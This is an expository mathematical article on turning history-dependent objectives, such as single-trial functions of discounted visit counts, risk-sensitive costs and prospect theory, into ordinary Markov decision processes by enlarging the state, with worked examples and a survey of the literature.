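# Reducing history-dependent objectives to Markov decision processes by adding discounted visit counts to the state

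## Decision processes, histories and discounted visit counts

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker, called the agent, acting in a partly random environment. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and incurs a cost. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Researchers have used the model to study inventories, queues and when to stop a search. It is also the usual model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

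In the standard model, costs add up over time, so the agent can ignore how it reached its current state. Its past costs are fixed, and its future costs depend only on its current state and what it does next. With other objectives, the agent may need to know its history. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must explore three rooms as evenly as possible. If we ignore the danger that the example places on the way to one of the rooms, a robot in the middle room does best to go to whichever side room it has visited less, but its current room doesn't indicate which one that is.

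A problem with a history-dependent objective can be turned into an ordinary MDP by giving the agent a memory and including its contents in the state. If the memory holds enough of the past, the standard MDP methods apply to the enlarged problem. When the objective depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, the memory can be a running discounted count of visits.

### States, histories and policies

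An MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), a distribution p_0 from which the environment draws the first state, a cost c(s,a) for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. One run of the process yields a trajectory s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, and so on without end. A cost that falls at step t counts with weight γ^t, so the agent's total expected cost under a policy π is

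J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ], with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

With γ = 0.9, a cost at step 10 counts for about a third of the same cost at step 0, and a cost at step 50 for about half a percent. The discount can also represent an uncertain lifetime. If the process stops with probability 1−γ after every step, it reaches step t with probability γ^t.

The history at step t is the sequence h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_t), which ends in the current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state ("in the middle room, toss a coin"). A Markov policy may also depend on the step number ("in the middle room, go left before step 10 and right afterwards"). A history-dependent policy may depend on the whole history ("go to the side room with fewer visits so far"). Every stationary policy is therefore a Markov policy, and every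 Markov policy is a history-dependent one.

For the ordinary discounted cost J, some stationary deterministic policy is at least as good as every history-dependent policy. This classical result is why one would want to turn other problems into MDPs.

### Expected and empirical occupancy

The expected occupancy of a policy π records how often the agent visits each state-action pair, with early visits weighing more than late ones:

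d_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

*On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) describes the occupancy of a pair as the expected number of visits to it, discounted or not. The weights γ^t sum to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ in the formula makes the occupancy a probability distribution over pairs. In the uncertain-lifetime reading, it is the distribution of the last pair the agent visits before the process stops.

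The empirical occupancy is the same frequency on one actual trajectory, with a 1 or a 0 in place of each probability:

d̂(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t 1(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. It is a random vector, because the trajectory is random, and its mean is the expected occupancy: E[d̂] = d_π. In practice one cuts the trajectory off after H steps, the truncation horizon, and replaces the factor 1−γ by (1−γ)/(1−γ^H) so that the entries still sum to 1.

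Suppose a process has one state and two actions, a and b, and γ = 1/2. Step t carries weight (1−γ)γ^t, which is 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. If the agent chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step, the expected occupancy of a is 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/2, and d_π = (1/2, 1/2).

The empirical occupancy of a in a single run can be far from its expected value of 1/2. If the coin produces a, b, a, b, … in strict alternation, the occupancy is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. If it produces a twice and then b for ever, the occupancy is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and if it produces only a, the occupancy is 1. In general, the occupancy of a is the number whose binary digits after the point are the coin tosses, with a written as 1 and b as 0. Because the tosses are fair and independent, this number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

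### Ordinary cost as a linear function

The discounted cost of a policy depends on the policy only through its expected occupancy. To see this, write out the expectation at each step and collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

J(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} c(s,a) P(s_t = s, a_t = a) = Σ_{s,a} c(s,a) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a) = (c·d_π) / (1−γ).

Here c·d_π multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. In the coin-tossing example, suppose a costs 1 and b costs 0. Then c·d_π = 1/2, and the discounted cost is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. This equals c·d_π/(1−γ), since 1−γ is also 1/2.

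Papers treat the factor differently. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) writes J = c·d_π without the factor, although its J does not include 1−γ. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) includes 1−γ in the definition of the total, so the identity is exact. The ranking of policies is the same either way, but the factor matters when comparing numerical values across papers.

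### Objectives that are not linear

A general-utility MDP (GUMDP) generalises the standard model by replacing the ordinary cost c·d with a function f of the occupancy d. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, and a linear f gives the standard model again. Many papers restrict f to convex functions, whose value at the average of two points is never above the average of their values at those points, and call these models convex MDPs. Three examples, all convex, recur in the literature on single trajectories.

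The first is even exploration. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent could usefully learn to do in an environment that offers no reward. One of their answers was to spread its visits over the states as uniformly as possible, with entropy as the measure of spread. They maximise entropy; in terms of cost the agent minimises the negative entropy

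f(d) = Σ d(s,a) log d(s,a),

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. (Hazan and colleagues apply it to states alone; Santos and colleagues write it over state-action pairs.) The function is 0 when all the weight sits on one pair and reaches its minimum, minus the logarithm of the number of pairs, when the weight is uniform.

In imitation, the agent tries to match the visit frequencies d_β of a demonstrator that follows some policy β. The objective is the squared distance between the agent's frequencies d and the demonstrator's, f(d) = ‖d − d_β‖², which is the sum of (d(s,a) − d_β(s,a))² over all state-action pairs. Visiting a pair too often is as bad as visiting it too rarely by the same amount, and a fixed reward per visit cannot reproduce this symmetry.

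In the last example, the agent is given cost vectors c_1, …, c_K and minimises the largest of the resulting costs, f(d) = max_k c_k·d. This objective comes from work on adversarial MDPs, where the costs may change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) can handle this min-max criterion, among other ways of scoring an episode. Each c_k·d is linear in d, but the maximum is not, because which cost is largest depends on d.

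Zahavy and colleagues prove that an ordinary cost cannot, in general, replace such an f. The one-state process shows why. Let x be the occupancy of a. An ordinary cost is then c(a)x + c(b)(1−x), which is linear in x. Its minimum lies at x = 0 or x = 1, unless c(a) = c(b), in which case every x is equally good. No choice of c(a) and c(b) therefore makes x = 1/2 the unique optimum, as negative entropy does.

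### One trial or infinitely many

With a non-linear f there are two ways to score a policy, and they differ in whether the averaging over trajectories happens before or after f:

- single-trial objective: F_1(π) = E[ f(d̂) ]
- infinite-trials objective: F_∞(π) = f( E[d̂] ) = f(d_π)

The single-trial objective computes f on each trajectory and averages the results, while the infinite-trials objective averages the trajectories first and then applies f once. The second is called "infinite-trials" because the mean of the empirical occupancies over K independent runs approaches d_π as K grows. Hazan and colleagues, and Rosenberg and Mansour, state their objectives in the infinite-trials form. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often care about the single-trial objective instead. For example, an investor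 who uses a trading strategy once, in one real market, cares about that result and not the average over markets that never happened.

When f is linear, F_1(π) and F_∞(π) are equal. If f(d) = c·d, then E[c·d̂] = c·E[d̂] = c·d_π, because the expectation of a weighted sum can be taken term by term. This is why the distinction hardly arises in the standard theory. When f is convex, Jensen's inequality gives F_∞(π) ≤ F_1(π) for every policy, as Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) note for the discounted setting in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*. The infinite-trials score can therefore be far too optimistic about a single run, but never too pessimistic.

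For the coin-tossing agent, we can calculate both objectives, and so the gap between them, exactly. Its expected occupancy is (1/2, 1/2), and its empirical occupancy is (x, 1−x), with x uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Function f | Infinite trials, f(E[d̂]) | Single trial, E[f(d̂)] |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost: a costs 1, b costs 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Negative entropy (natural logarithm) | −log 2 ≈ −0.69 | −1/2 |
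| Squared distance to a demonstrator at (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/6 |
| Worst of two costs, one charging 1 for a, the other 1 for b | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The agent imitates the demonstrator perfectly under the infinite-trials objective, but on a single trial it almost never matches the demonstrator exactly. Part of this gap comes from the heavy discount, which means the first toss alone determines half of the occupancy. A γ closer to 1 would narrow the gap in this example. The infinite-trials and single-trial objectives can also favour different policies, because the infinite-trials objective does not account for variation between runs.

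### What a reduction is

Standard methods may still handle an objective outside the standard model if one changes the state. Objectives that are not functions of the occupancy can also require such a change. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards (costs with the sign changed) that depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history. They proved that for some pairs of environment and task, no such reward captures the task. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. A reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions best in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are also optimal. In another example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

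The theorem establishes only that such cases exist. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong. The one-state process with two actions is a counterexample, because rewards can make only *a*, only *b*, or both actions optimal, and no other set of acceptable policies is possible.

We can fix the grid example by storing the direction of the first move in the state and charging a cost of 1 for every later move in a different direction. The wanted behaviour is then exactly the behaviour with zero total cost. This is a simple example of a reduction. In a reduction, we build an ordinary MDP whose augmented state combines the state of the world with a summary of the past, chosen so that the objective becomes a sum of costs on augmented states. We then solve that MDP and run its policy in the original problem,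 updating the summary as we go.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives a precise version of this reduction for rewards that depend on the sequence of states so far. In one example, a condition p is false in one state and true in the other, and the agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. If the reward were attached to the second state, an agent that stayed there would keep receiving it. Adding one bit that records whether p has been true before solves the problem. The two world states become four augmented states, and only one of them carries the reward. The paper requires an equivalent MDP to have the same starting point, available actions and transition probabilities as the original problem. Each possible transition of the world must correspond to exactly one transition of the augmented state, and the rewards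 must agree along matching sequences. Under these conditions, every policy for the augmented MDP translates into a history-dependent policy for the original problem with the same value.

A reduction should at least preserve the optimal value, so that the lowest cost attainable in the new MDP equals the lowest attainable in the original problem. An optimal policy of the MDP should also translate back into an optimal policy of the original, because the optimal value is of little use without a way to achieve it. The definition of Thiébaux and colleagues guarantees both properties. Because sequences in the two problems match, any history-dependent policy carries over to the augmented MDP with the same value. In an ordinary discounted MDP, some stationary policy does at least as well as any history-dependent one. The best stationary policy on augmented states therefore does as well as the best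 history-dependent policy in the original problem.

Ideally, a reduction preserves the value of every policy, not only the best one. Deleting some plainly bad actions, for example, would preserve the optimal value but not the values of policies that use those actions. Preserving every value matters because algorithms for large problems rarely find the exact optimum. If all values are preserved, a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the augmented MDP is also within ε of the best in the original, so the error guarantees of standard methods apply to the original problem too.

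Using the entire history as the summary always works for a finite-horizon problem, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a practical summary should discard some of the past. For objectives of the form E[f(d̂)], a natural candidate is the running occupancy, a vector whose entry for the pair visited at step t increases by γ^t.

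## Earlier reductions that carry accumulated reward in the state

Researchers added summaries of the past to the state long before anyone used visit counts for this purpose. Many of these summaries are a single number, such as the total cost so far.

Kreps (1977), in *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I*, studied how to maximise the expected value of an arbitrary utility function on whole sequences of states. Kreps used a summary that retains enough about past rewards for the agent to choose optimally from the current state and the summary alone. If only the total reward matters, the total so far is such a summary. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, Kreps examined when the optimal rule can also ignore the time step. This required the preferences to be stationary, meaning roughly that the agent's ranking of possible futures does not change merely because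 time has passed.

### Reward conditions as labels on states

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) study rewards that depend on earlier events. For example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand. They write each condition as a formula in a temporal logic that refers only to the past, with operators such as "at the previous step" and "at some point so far". The agent earns the reward at every step where the formula is true.

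Their algorithm works backwards from the formula to find out what the agent must remember. Suppose the agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. It can earn the reward at the next step only if P was true one step ago, and at the step after that only if P is true now, which the agent can see. If P and Q are the only facts about the world, there are four world states, and 12 augmented states are enough. In the two states where Q is true, a label records whether P held at each of the last two steps, which gives four labels per state. In the two states where Q is false, the agent can't earn a reward now, so the label only needs to record whether P held one step ago, which gives two labels per state.

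The policies of the resulting MDP have the same values as the corresponding history-dependent policies, much as in the later definition of Thiébaux and colleagues. The labels work like the states of a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many memory states that reads the trajectory step by step, so Bacchus and colleagues can remove superfluous labels with a variant of a standard algorithm for shrinking automata. Some conditions still need many labels. For example, if the reward depends on whether P was true n steps ago, the agent has to remember the last n values of P, which takes 2^n labels.

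Labels work well for recording whether an event happened, but less well when the objective depends on an amount, such as the total money spent, because the total may take infinitely many values.

### Adding the accumulated cost

Suppose the agent minimises E[u(Z)], where Z is the discounted cost accumulated over H steps and u is any function. With u(z) = z this is the ordinary problem. A convex u makes large totals disproportionately bad, so the agent becomes risk-averse. The function can also have jumps, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mining company that pays a penalty if it delivers less than it promised its customers. Whether the company should risk an exploratory excavation late in the year depends on how much it has already mined.

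We can turn this problem into an MDP in three steps:

1. Start in the augmented state (s_0, 0), where the second entry is the accumulated cost z.
2. When the agent takes action a in state (s, z) at step t, draw s' from P(· | s, a) as before and set z' = z + γ^t c(s,a). Charge nothing yet.
3. After H steps, charge u(z) once.

The next augmented state depends only on the current one, the action and the time step, and the total charge on a trajectory is exactly u(Z). Standard backward induction therefore applies. Set V_H(s,z) = u(z), and for earlier steps compute

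V_t(s,z) = min_a Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}(s', z + γ^t c(s,a)).

The lowest attainable value of E[u(Z)] from s_0 is V_0(s_0, 0).

The time step enters the update only through the discount weight γ^t, so we can store this weight in the state as w, start it at 1 and multiply it by γ at every step. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) keeps both the accumulated cost and the discount weight in the state. It minimises the certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]), which is the sure cost that the agent finds as bad as the random cost Z. For an increasing u, this ranks policies in the same order as E[u(Z)]. The paper also shows that value iteration, the standard method of repeatedly updating V, finds the lowest discounted cost over an infinite horizon. If the agent cannot observe part of the world or its own costs, it does not know its total cost so far. The augmented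 state in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) therefore holds a joint probability distribution over the hidden part of the world and the total cost.

An example from Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, shows why the discount weight matters. Let γ = 1/2 and u(z) = e^z, and let the agent choose between two gambles at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. We convert the example's rewards to costs by subtracting them from 5. The first gamble then has a cost of 1 or 5 with equal probability, for an average of 3. The second has a cost of 4 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, for an average of 3.6. At step 0, the expected value of e^cost is about 75.6 for the first gamble and 49.2 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. At step 2, discounting multiplies the costs by 1/4 and the expected values become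 about 2.39 and 2.55, so the agent switches to the first gamble and chooses it from then on.

The agent in this example doesn't need to know its accumulated cost z. Since e^(z + future cost) = e^z · e^(future cost), past costs multiply the value of every action by the same factor. With most other functions u, the agent needs both the accumulated cost and the weight.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, treated an objective that does not have the form E[u(Z)] at first sight. Average-Value-at-Risk, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the average cost over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 per cent. If α is the share of outcomes that count as worst, it equals

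min_b { b + E[max(0, Z − b)] / α }.

For a fixed b, the expectation has the required form with u(z) = max(0, z − b). We can then solve an ordinary MDP for each b and run a one-dimensional search for the best b. The accumulated cost matters because an agent far below b can take a high-cost step without increasing u, whereas once it has passed b, every further unit of cost increases u by one.

### From a final charge to step costs

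In the construction above, the agent incurs a cost only at the end. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle et al., 2024) spreads this cost over the steps. It also allows any function f of the whole sequence of costs, not only functions of their sum.

They illustrate the need for memory with a two-step problem. With the signs changed, the agent minimizes the expected value of the larger of its two costs. It has no choice at the first step, where the cost is −1 or 1 with equal probability (a negative cost is a gain). At the second step, action a_0 always costs 0, while a_1 costs −1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1.

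If the first cost was 1, action a_0 leaves the maximum at 1 and a_1 raises it to 1.1 on average, so a_0 is better. If the first cost was −1, a_0 gives a maximum of 0, while a_1 gives −1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, an average of −0.7, so a_1 is better. The world state is the same in both cases, so the agent must remember the first cost to choose the better action. With this memory, it achieves an expected maximum of (1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15.

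Nägele and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm that doesn't remember costs, always chooses a_0 and scores 0.5. This comparison exaggerates the value of memory, because an agent without memory could always choose a_1 and score 0.2. Memory improves on that by only 0.05.

To obtain step costs, they charge the agent for the change in the objective at each step:

c'_t = f(c_0, …, c_t) − f(c_0, …, c_{t−1}), where f of the empty sequence is 0.

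Each intermediate value of f is added once and subtracted once, so these charges sum to the final value of f. For the maximum, the agent needs to remember only the largest cost so far, m. After the first step, the charge for a new cost c is max(0, c − m). In the example, a first cost of −1 followed by a_0 gives charges of −1 and 1, which sum to the correct maximum of 0.

Other objectives need different memories:

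| Objective | Memory | Charge for a new value c |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cost | Largest so far, m | max(0, c − m) |
| Lowest value found in a search | Lowest so far, b | min(0, c − b) |
| Average cost | Total T and number of steps n | (T + c)/(n + 1) − T/n |

(The formulas hold from the second step on. The first charge is simply c.)

Nägele and colleagues show that the agent needs to remember at most k + 1 numbers if f depends only on the time step and k quantities that the agent can update one cost at a time. For the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average of an investment's returns by their standard deviation, these numbers are the average return, the average squared return and the number of steps.

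Every policy on the augmented states provably has the same expected value in the original problem and in the new MDP. Several original trajectories may correspond to one augmented trajectory, but they all have the same value of f, and their probabilities add up to the probability of the augmented trajectory. The proof covers undiscounted problems that end after finitely many steps. If an algorithm discounts the charges again by γ^t, the intermediate values no longer cancel.

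Training on the exact objective helped in some of their experiments. One task was to simplify ZX-diagrams, which are graphs that represent quantum processes. An agent trained to optimise the best diagram found during a search needed about half as many training steps to reach optimal performance as one trained to maximise the ordinary sum of rewards. In a trading task, an agent trained on the exact Sharpe ratio reached 13.33 on the training years, against 10.51 for one trained on a common approximation. The two scored about the same on later test years (0.51 and 0.53), which suggests that the first agent's higher training score came mostly from fitting the training data more closely.

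### Why the full history adds nothing

The equality that Nägele and colleagues prove starts from a policy on augmented states, so by itself it does not rule out a better policy that uses the full history. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, start from any history-dependent policy and prove that some policy that sees only the world state, the accumulated reward and the time step yields the same distribution of total reward. Their result applies to finite-horizon problems in which the state and action determine the reward.

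We can construct such a policy by averaging. When the new policy reaches the pair (s,z) at step t, it chooses each action with the probability

π̄_t(a | s, z) = P_π(a_t = a | s_t = s, z_t = z).

This is how often π would choose a, averaged over all the histories that lead to (s,z) at that step. Both policies begin with the same distribution over (s,z). If these distributions agree at step t, the distributions over (s,z,a) also agree, by the definition of π̄. The probabilities of the next pair (s',z') depend only on s, z, a and t, so the distributions over (s,z) agree at step t+1. By induction they agree at the end, where z is the final total. The two policies may still produce different distributions over whole trajectories.

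Adding the accumulated reward to the state is therefore enough for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the final total. Lepel and Barakat apply this to cumulative prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people judge risky prospects. In this model, people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and distort probabilities, typically overweighting rare events.

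Even with enough memory, however, the problem does not become an ordinary MDP, because the distorted probabilities break the recursion behind dynamic programming and the best policy may need to randomise. Suppose an agent can take a sure gain of 1 or toss a fair coin for a gain of 1.5 or nothing. Let the distortion replace the probability p of exceeding any given gain by √p. The sure gain is then worth 1 and the coin toss about 1.06, but a policy that picks the coin toss with probability 0.4 is worth about 1.12. In an ordinary MDP, randomising between two actions can never beat both. Instead of using dynamic programming, Lepel and Barakat improve the policy by following the gradient of the objective.

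### Rescaling the total to remove the time step

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, store a rescaled total in place of the accumulated reward and the discount weight. They call it stock, and credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it and Kreps with outlining a similar quantity for undiscounted problems. In terms of costs, the stock y follows the rule

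y' = (y + c(s,a)) / γ.

The stock can be read as the negative of a remaining budget, and dividing by γ expresses that budget in terms of costs at the current step. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the agent wants to keep its total discounted cost below 1.5, so its stock starts at −1.5. After a cost of 1 at step 0, the stock is (−1.5 + 1)/(1/2) = −1. The remaining budget is 0.5 as measured at step 0, but costs at step 1 count only half as much, so it is equivalent to a budget of 1 at step 1. If step 1 has no cost, the stock becomes −2.

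Repeating the update shows that

y_0 + Z = γ^t (y_t + G_t),

where Z is now the total discounted cost over the whole trajectory and G_t is the cost from step t onwards, discounted as if step t were the start. The agent controls G_t and knows y_t. It can ignore the time step if the factor γ^t does not affect which distributions of y_t + G_t it prefers. For an objective E[u(y_0 + Z)], Ávila Pires and colleagues require that, for some α strictly between 0 and 1 and every x,

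u(γx) = α u(x) + (1 − α) u(0).

The functions |x| and max(0, x) satisfy this with α = γ, and x² satisfies it with α = γ². The exponential function does not, which is consistent with the example where the agent switched gambles as the discount weight fell. The guarantees for infinite horizons also require u to have a bounded slope, so they cover |x| and max(0, x) but not x².

The same condition yields step costs for discounted problems. At each step, the agent is charged α u(y') − u(y) + (1 − α) u(0), with discount factor α. The discounted charge at step t equals the change in u(y_0 + accumulated cost), so the intermediate values cancel as they do in the undiscounted construction of Nägele and colleagues.

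The starting stock can also encode a target, which lets one agent handle many tasks. In an undiscounted example, the agent minimises |y| and each apple it collects adds 1 to y, so it collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this principle to train a neural network to play the video game Pong, and the single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its starting stock. A drawback is that the stock can grow as fast as γ^(−t), whereas the discounted total stays bounded when the step costs are bounded.

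### From one total to a vector of totals

The stock can also be a vector, for example in homeostatic regulation, where an animal tries to keep several internal quantities close to their ideal levels. The objective penalises the distance between a vector of totals and a target vector, as the imitation objective does for visit frequencies.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also uses vectors of accumulated rewards, with one entry per goal. Vamplew and colleagues describe counterparts of the infinite-trials and single-trial objectives for these vectors, and note that some learning algorithms may need to include past rewards in the state when the utility is non-linear.

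Visit counts fit into this framework if we treat each state-action pair as a separate goal. Let e_{s,a} be the vector with a 1 in the entry for (s,a) and 0 everywhere else, and use it in place of the cost c(s,a). The update of the accumulated cost then becomes

o' = o + γ^t e_{s,a},

which is the update of the running occupancy. If we multiply the final vector by (1−γ)/(1−γ^H) and apply f, the expected result is the single-trial objective.

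Every accumulated cost z in the earlier constructions can be computed from the running occupancy o, since z = c·o for any cost function c on state-action pairs. For some objectives, the agent needs less information than o contains. If f is the largest of K costs, for example, the K accumulated costs are enough. The entries of o always add up to 1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1), so o also determines the time step, unlike a single total.

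## From average visit frequencies to a single trajectory, 2019 to 2025

To find policies that explore an environment evenly, Hazan and colleagues optimised a function of the expected occupancy. Much of the later work on convex objectives, including that of Zahavy and colleagues, did the same. An agent gains nothing from remembering its past under this infinite-trials objective, so for several years researchers had little reason to consider policies with memory.

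### Why memory does not change the average

For every history-dependent policy π, some stationary policy has exactly the same expected occupancy. To construct it, write d_π(s) for the occupancy of a state, which is the sum of d_π(s,a) over all actions, and let

π̃(a | s) = d_π(s,a) / d_π(s).

This is the discounted share of visits to s on which π takes action a. In states that π never visits, π̃ can take any action.

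To prove that π̃ has the same occupancy as π, we look at how visits flow into a state. The agent can be in state s' because it started there or because it moved there from some other pair (s,a). The next state depends only on the current state and action, even if the agent chose that action by looking at its whole history. Every policy therefore satisfies

d_π(s') = (1−γ) p_0(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a) P(s' | s, a).

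The definition of π̃ lets us replace d_π(s,a) with d_π(s) π̃(a | s). This gives a system of linear equations for the state occupancies of π, which the state occupancies of π̃ also satisfy. The system has only one solution, because the sum of the absolute differences between any two solutions is at most γ times itself and must therefore be zero. So π and π̃ have the same state occupancies, and multiplying these by π̃(a | s) shows that they have the same state-action occupancies too.

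Hazan and colleagues take this result from Puterman's textbook on MDPs. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) knew of it only from unpublished lecture notes. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, they proved a more general version that covers infinite state spaces and some undiscounted problems.

If the new policy may also use the time step, it can match π's distribution over states and actions at every step. In state s at step t, it chooses a with π's average probability of doing so, P(a_t = a | s_t = s). The proof is Lepel and Barakat's induction for accumulated rewards, without the reward. This version also covers undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps.

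Since the infinite-trials objective f(d_π) depends on the policy only through d_π, the best stationary policy is as good as the best history-dependent one. The flow equations are linear in the occupancy, and every non-negative solution is the occupancy of some policy. If f is convex, finding the best occupancy is therefore a convex optimisation problem, and the formula for π̃ gives a policy with that occupancy.

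However, two policies with the same expected occupancy can produce different trajectories. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a process has one state, in which action a_1 continues the run and action a_2 ends it. Suppose a policy always takes a_1 twice and then a_2, and γ = 0.9. The discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for a_1 and 0.81 for a_2, so π̃ takes a_1 with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70, at every step. Both policies have the same expected discounted visit counts, but every run of the original policy lasts exactly three actions, while under π̃ about 30% of runs end after one action and only about 15% last exactly three.

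An agent can have perfect average visit frequencies and still do poorly on every run. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues builds a mixture of policies. In each round, it estimates the occupancy d of the current mixture, uses the gradient of f at d as a cost vector, finds a good policy for that cost with a standard method, and adds this policy to the mixture with a small weight. If f is smooth, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the optimum grows like (1/ε) log(1/ε). To run the mixture, the agent draws one of the policies at the start and follows it for the whole trajectory. If one policy explores only the left half of a building and another only the right half, an equal mixture of the two covers the building evenly on average, but each trajectory misses half of it.

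### Two rooms and a single visit

In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) argued that exploration should be judged on single trajectories. In their main example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit every state once. Under a stationary policy that is optimal for average visit frequencies, the agent tosses a coin to choose a room, walks through it, returns to the middle and tosses again. If the tosses are fair and independent, half of the runs cover both rooms, and the rest cover one room twice and miss the other. (The paper describes left–left, right–right and one of each as equally likely, which does not fit independent tosses.) An agent that remembers where it has been covers both rooms every time.

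They therefore maximise the expected entropy of the visit frequencies in one episode, where the frequency of a state is the share of the T steps that the agent spends there. With the sign changed, this is an undiscounted version of the single-trial objective.

The two-room example makes a strong case against stationary policies but a weaker one against Markov policies in general. If the policy can depend on the time step, the agent can go left at the first step and right at the step when it returns to the middle. This works whenever the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, because a deterministic history-dependent policy then produces only one trajectory, which a time-dependent policy can replay step by step.

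Memory becomes necessary when chance affects where the agent has been. Suppose each room is a single state and the agent starts in the left or right room with equal probability. It then steps into the middle room and from there into the left or right room, where the episode ends. If it remembers its starting room, it can always choose the other one and spend a third of the episode in each state, for an entropy of log 3 ≈ 1.10. A Markov policy returns to the starting room half the time, whatever probability it gives to going left, and the entropy of those runs is only 0.64. Its expected entropy is therefore 0.87.

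Mutti and colleagues prove in general that some deterministic history-dependent policy is optimal, both from the start and after any history. A Markov policy can fall short wherever the best action depends on the past. They show that if the Markov policy takes the best action with probability p, it loses at least (1−p) times the gap between the best attainable entropy and the second best.

An optimal Markov policy doesn't always have to randomise in such states, though they also argue that it does. In the three-step example above, the best second room depends on the first, but a Markov policy that always goes left does as well as one that tosses a coin.

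The experiments compare the best history-dependent policy with the best stationary one in two small environments, with 100 runs each. The first environment is a three-state version of the two rooms, with episodes of nine steps. From the middle state, the history-dependent policy goes left if it arrived from the right and right if it arrived from the left, so it follows an optimal trajectory in every run. The stationary policy goes left or right with equal probability, and often visits one side more than the other.

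The second environment, River Swim, also has three states, and its episodes last ten steps. The hard part is reaching the far state from the starting state. The two policies are about equally good at this, but only the policy with memory then evens out its visits to the other states. Both environments are tiny, and the comparison leaves out time-dependent policies, which would remove the gap in some environments. Mutti and colleagues state that time-dependent policies give similar results when the environment is stochastic.

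### The full history as the state

To find the best policy with memory, Mutti and colleagues build an extended MDP, whose state is the full history. In terms of costs, the construction is as follows:

1. The extended states are all histories of up to T states. The process starts in a history that contains only s_0.
2. When the agent takes action a after a history h that ends in s, the environment draws s' from P(· | s, a) as before. The next extended state is h with a and s' added at the end.
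3. All costs are zero until the history contains T states. The agent then pays f(d_h), where d_h holds the visit frequencies in h.

The last state in h determines the probabilities of the next extended state, so this is an ordinary MDP. A Markov policy on extended states is the same thing as a history-dependent policy in the original problem. It produces each complete history h with the same probability in both, so its expected cost in the extended MDP is

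Σ_h P_π(h) f(d_h) = E[f(d_h)],

which is the single-trial objective. The argument does not require f to be convex.

In the three-step example, backward induction compares the final costs. After the agent starts on the left and moves to the middle, the final cost is −1.10 if it goes right and −0.64 if it goes left, so it goes right. After starting on the right, it goes left. The extended MDP has a separate state for each of these histories, whereas the original process has the same state for both.

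Every finite-horizon MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. The single-trial objective therefore always has an optimal policy that never randomises, as long as the policy may use the history. Under the infinite-trials objective, by contrast, a stationary policy may have to randomise to be optimal. Randomising spreads its visits across runs, whereas an agent with memory can spread them within a single run.

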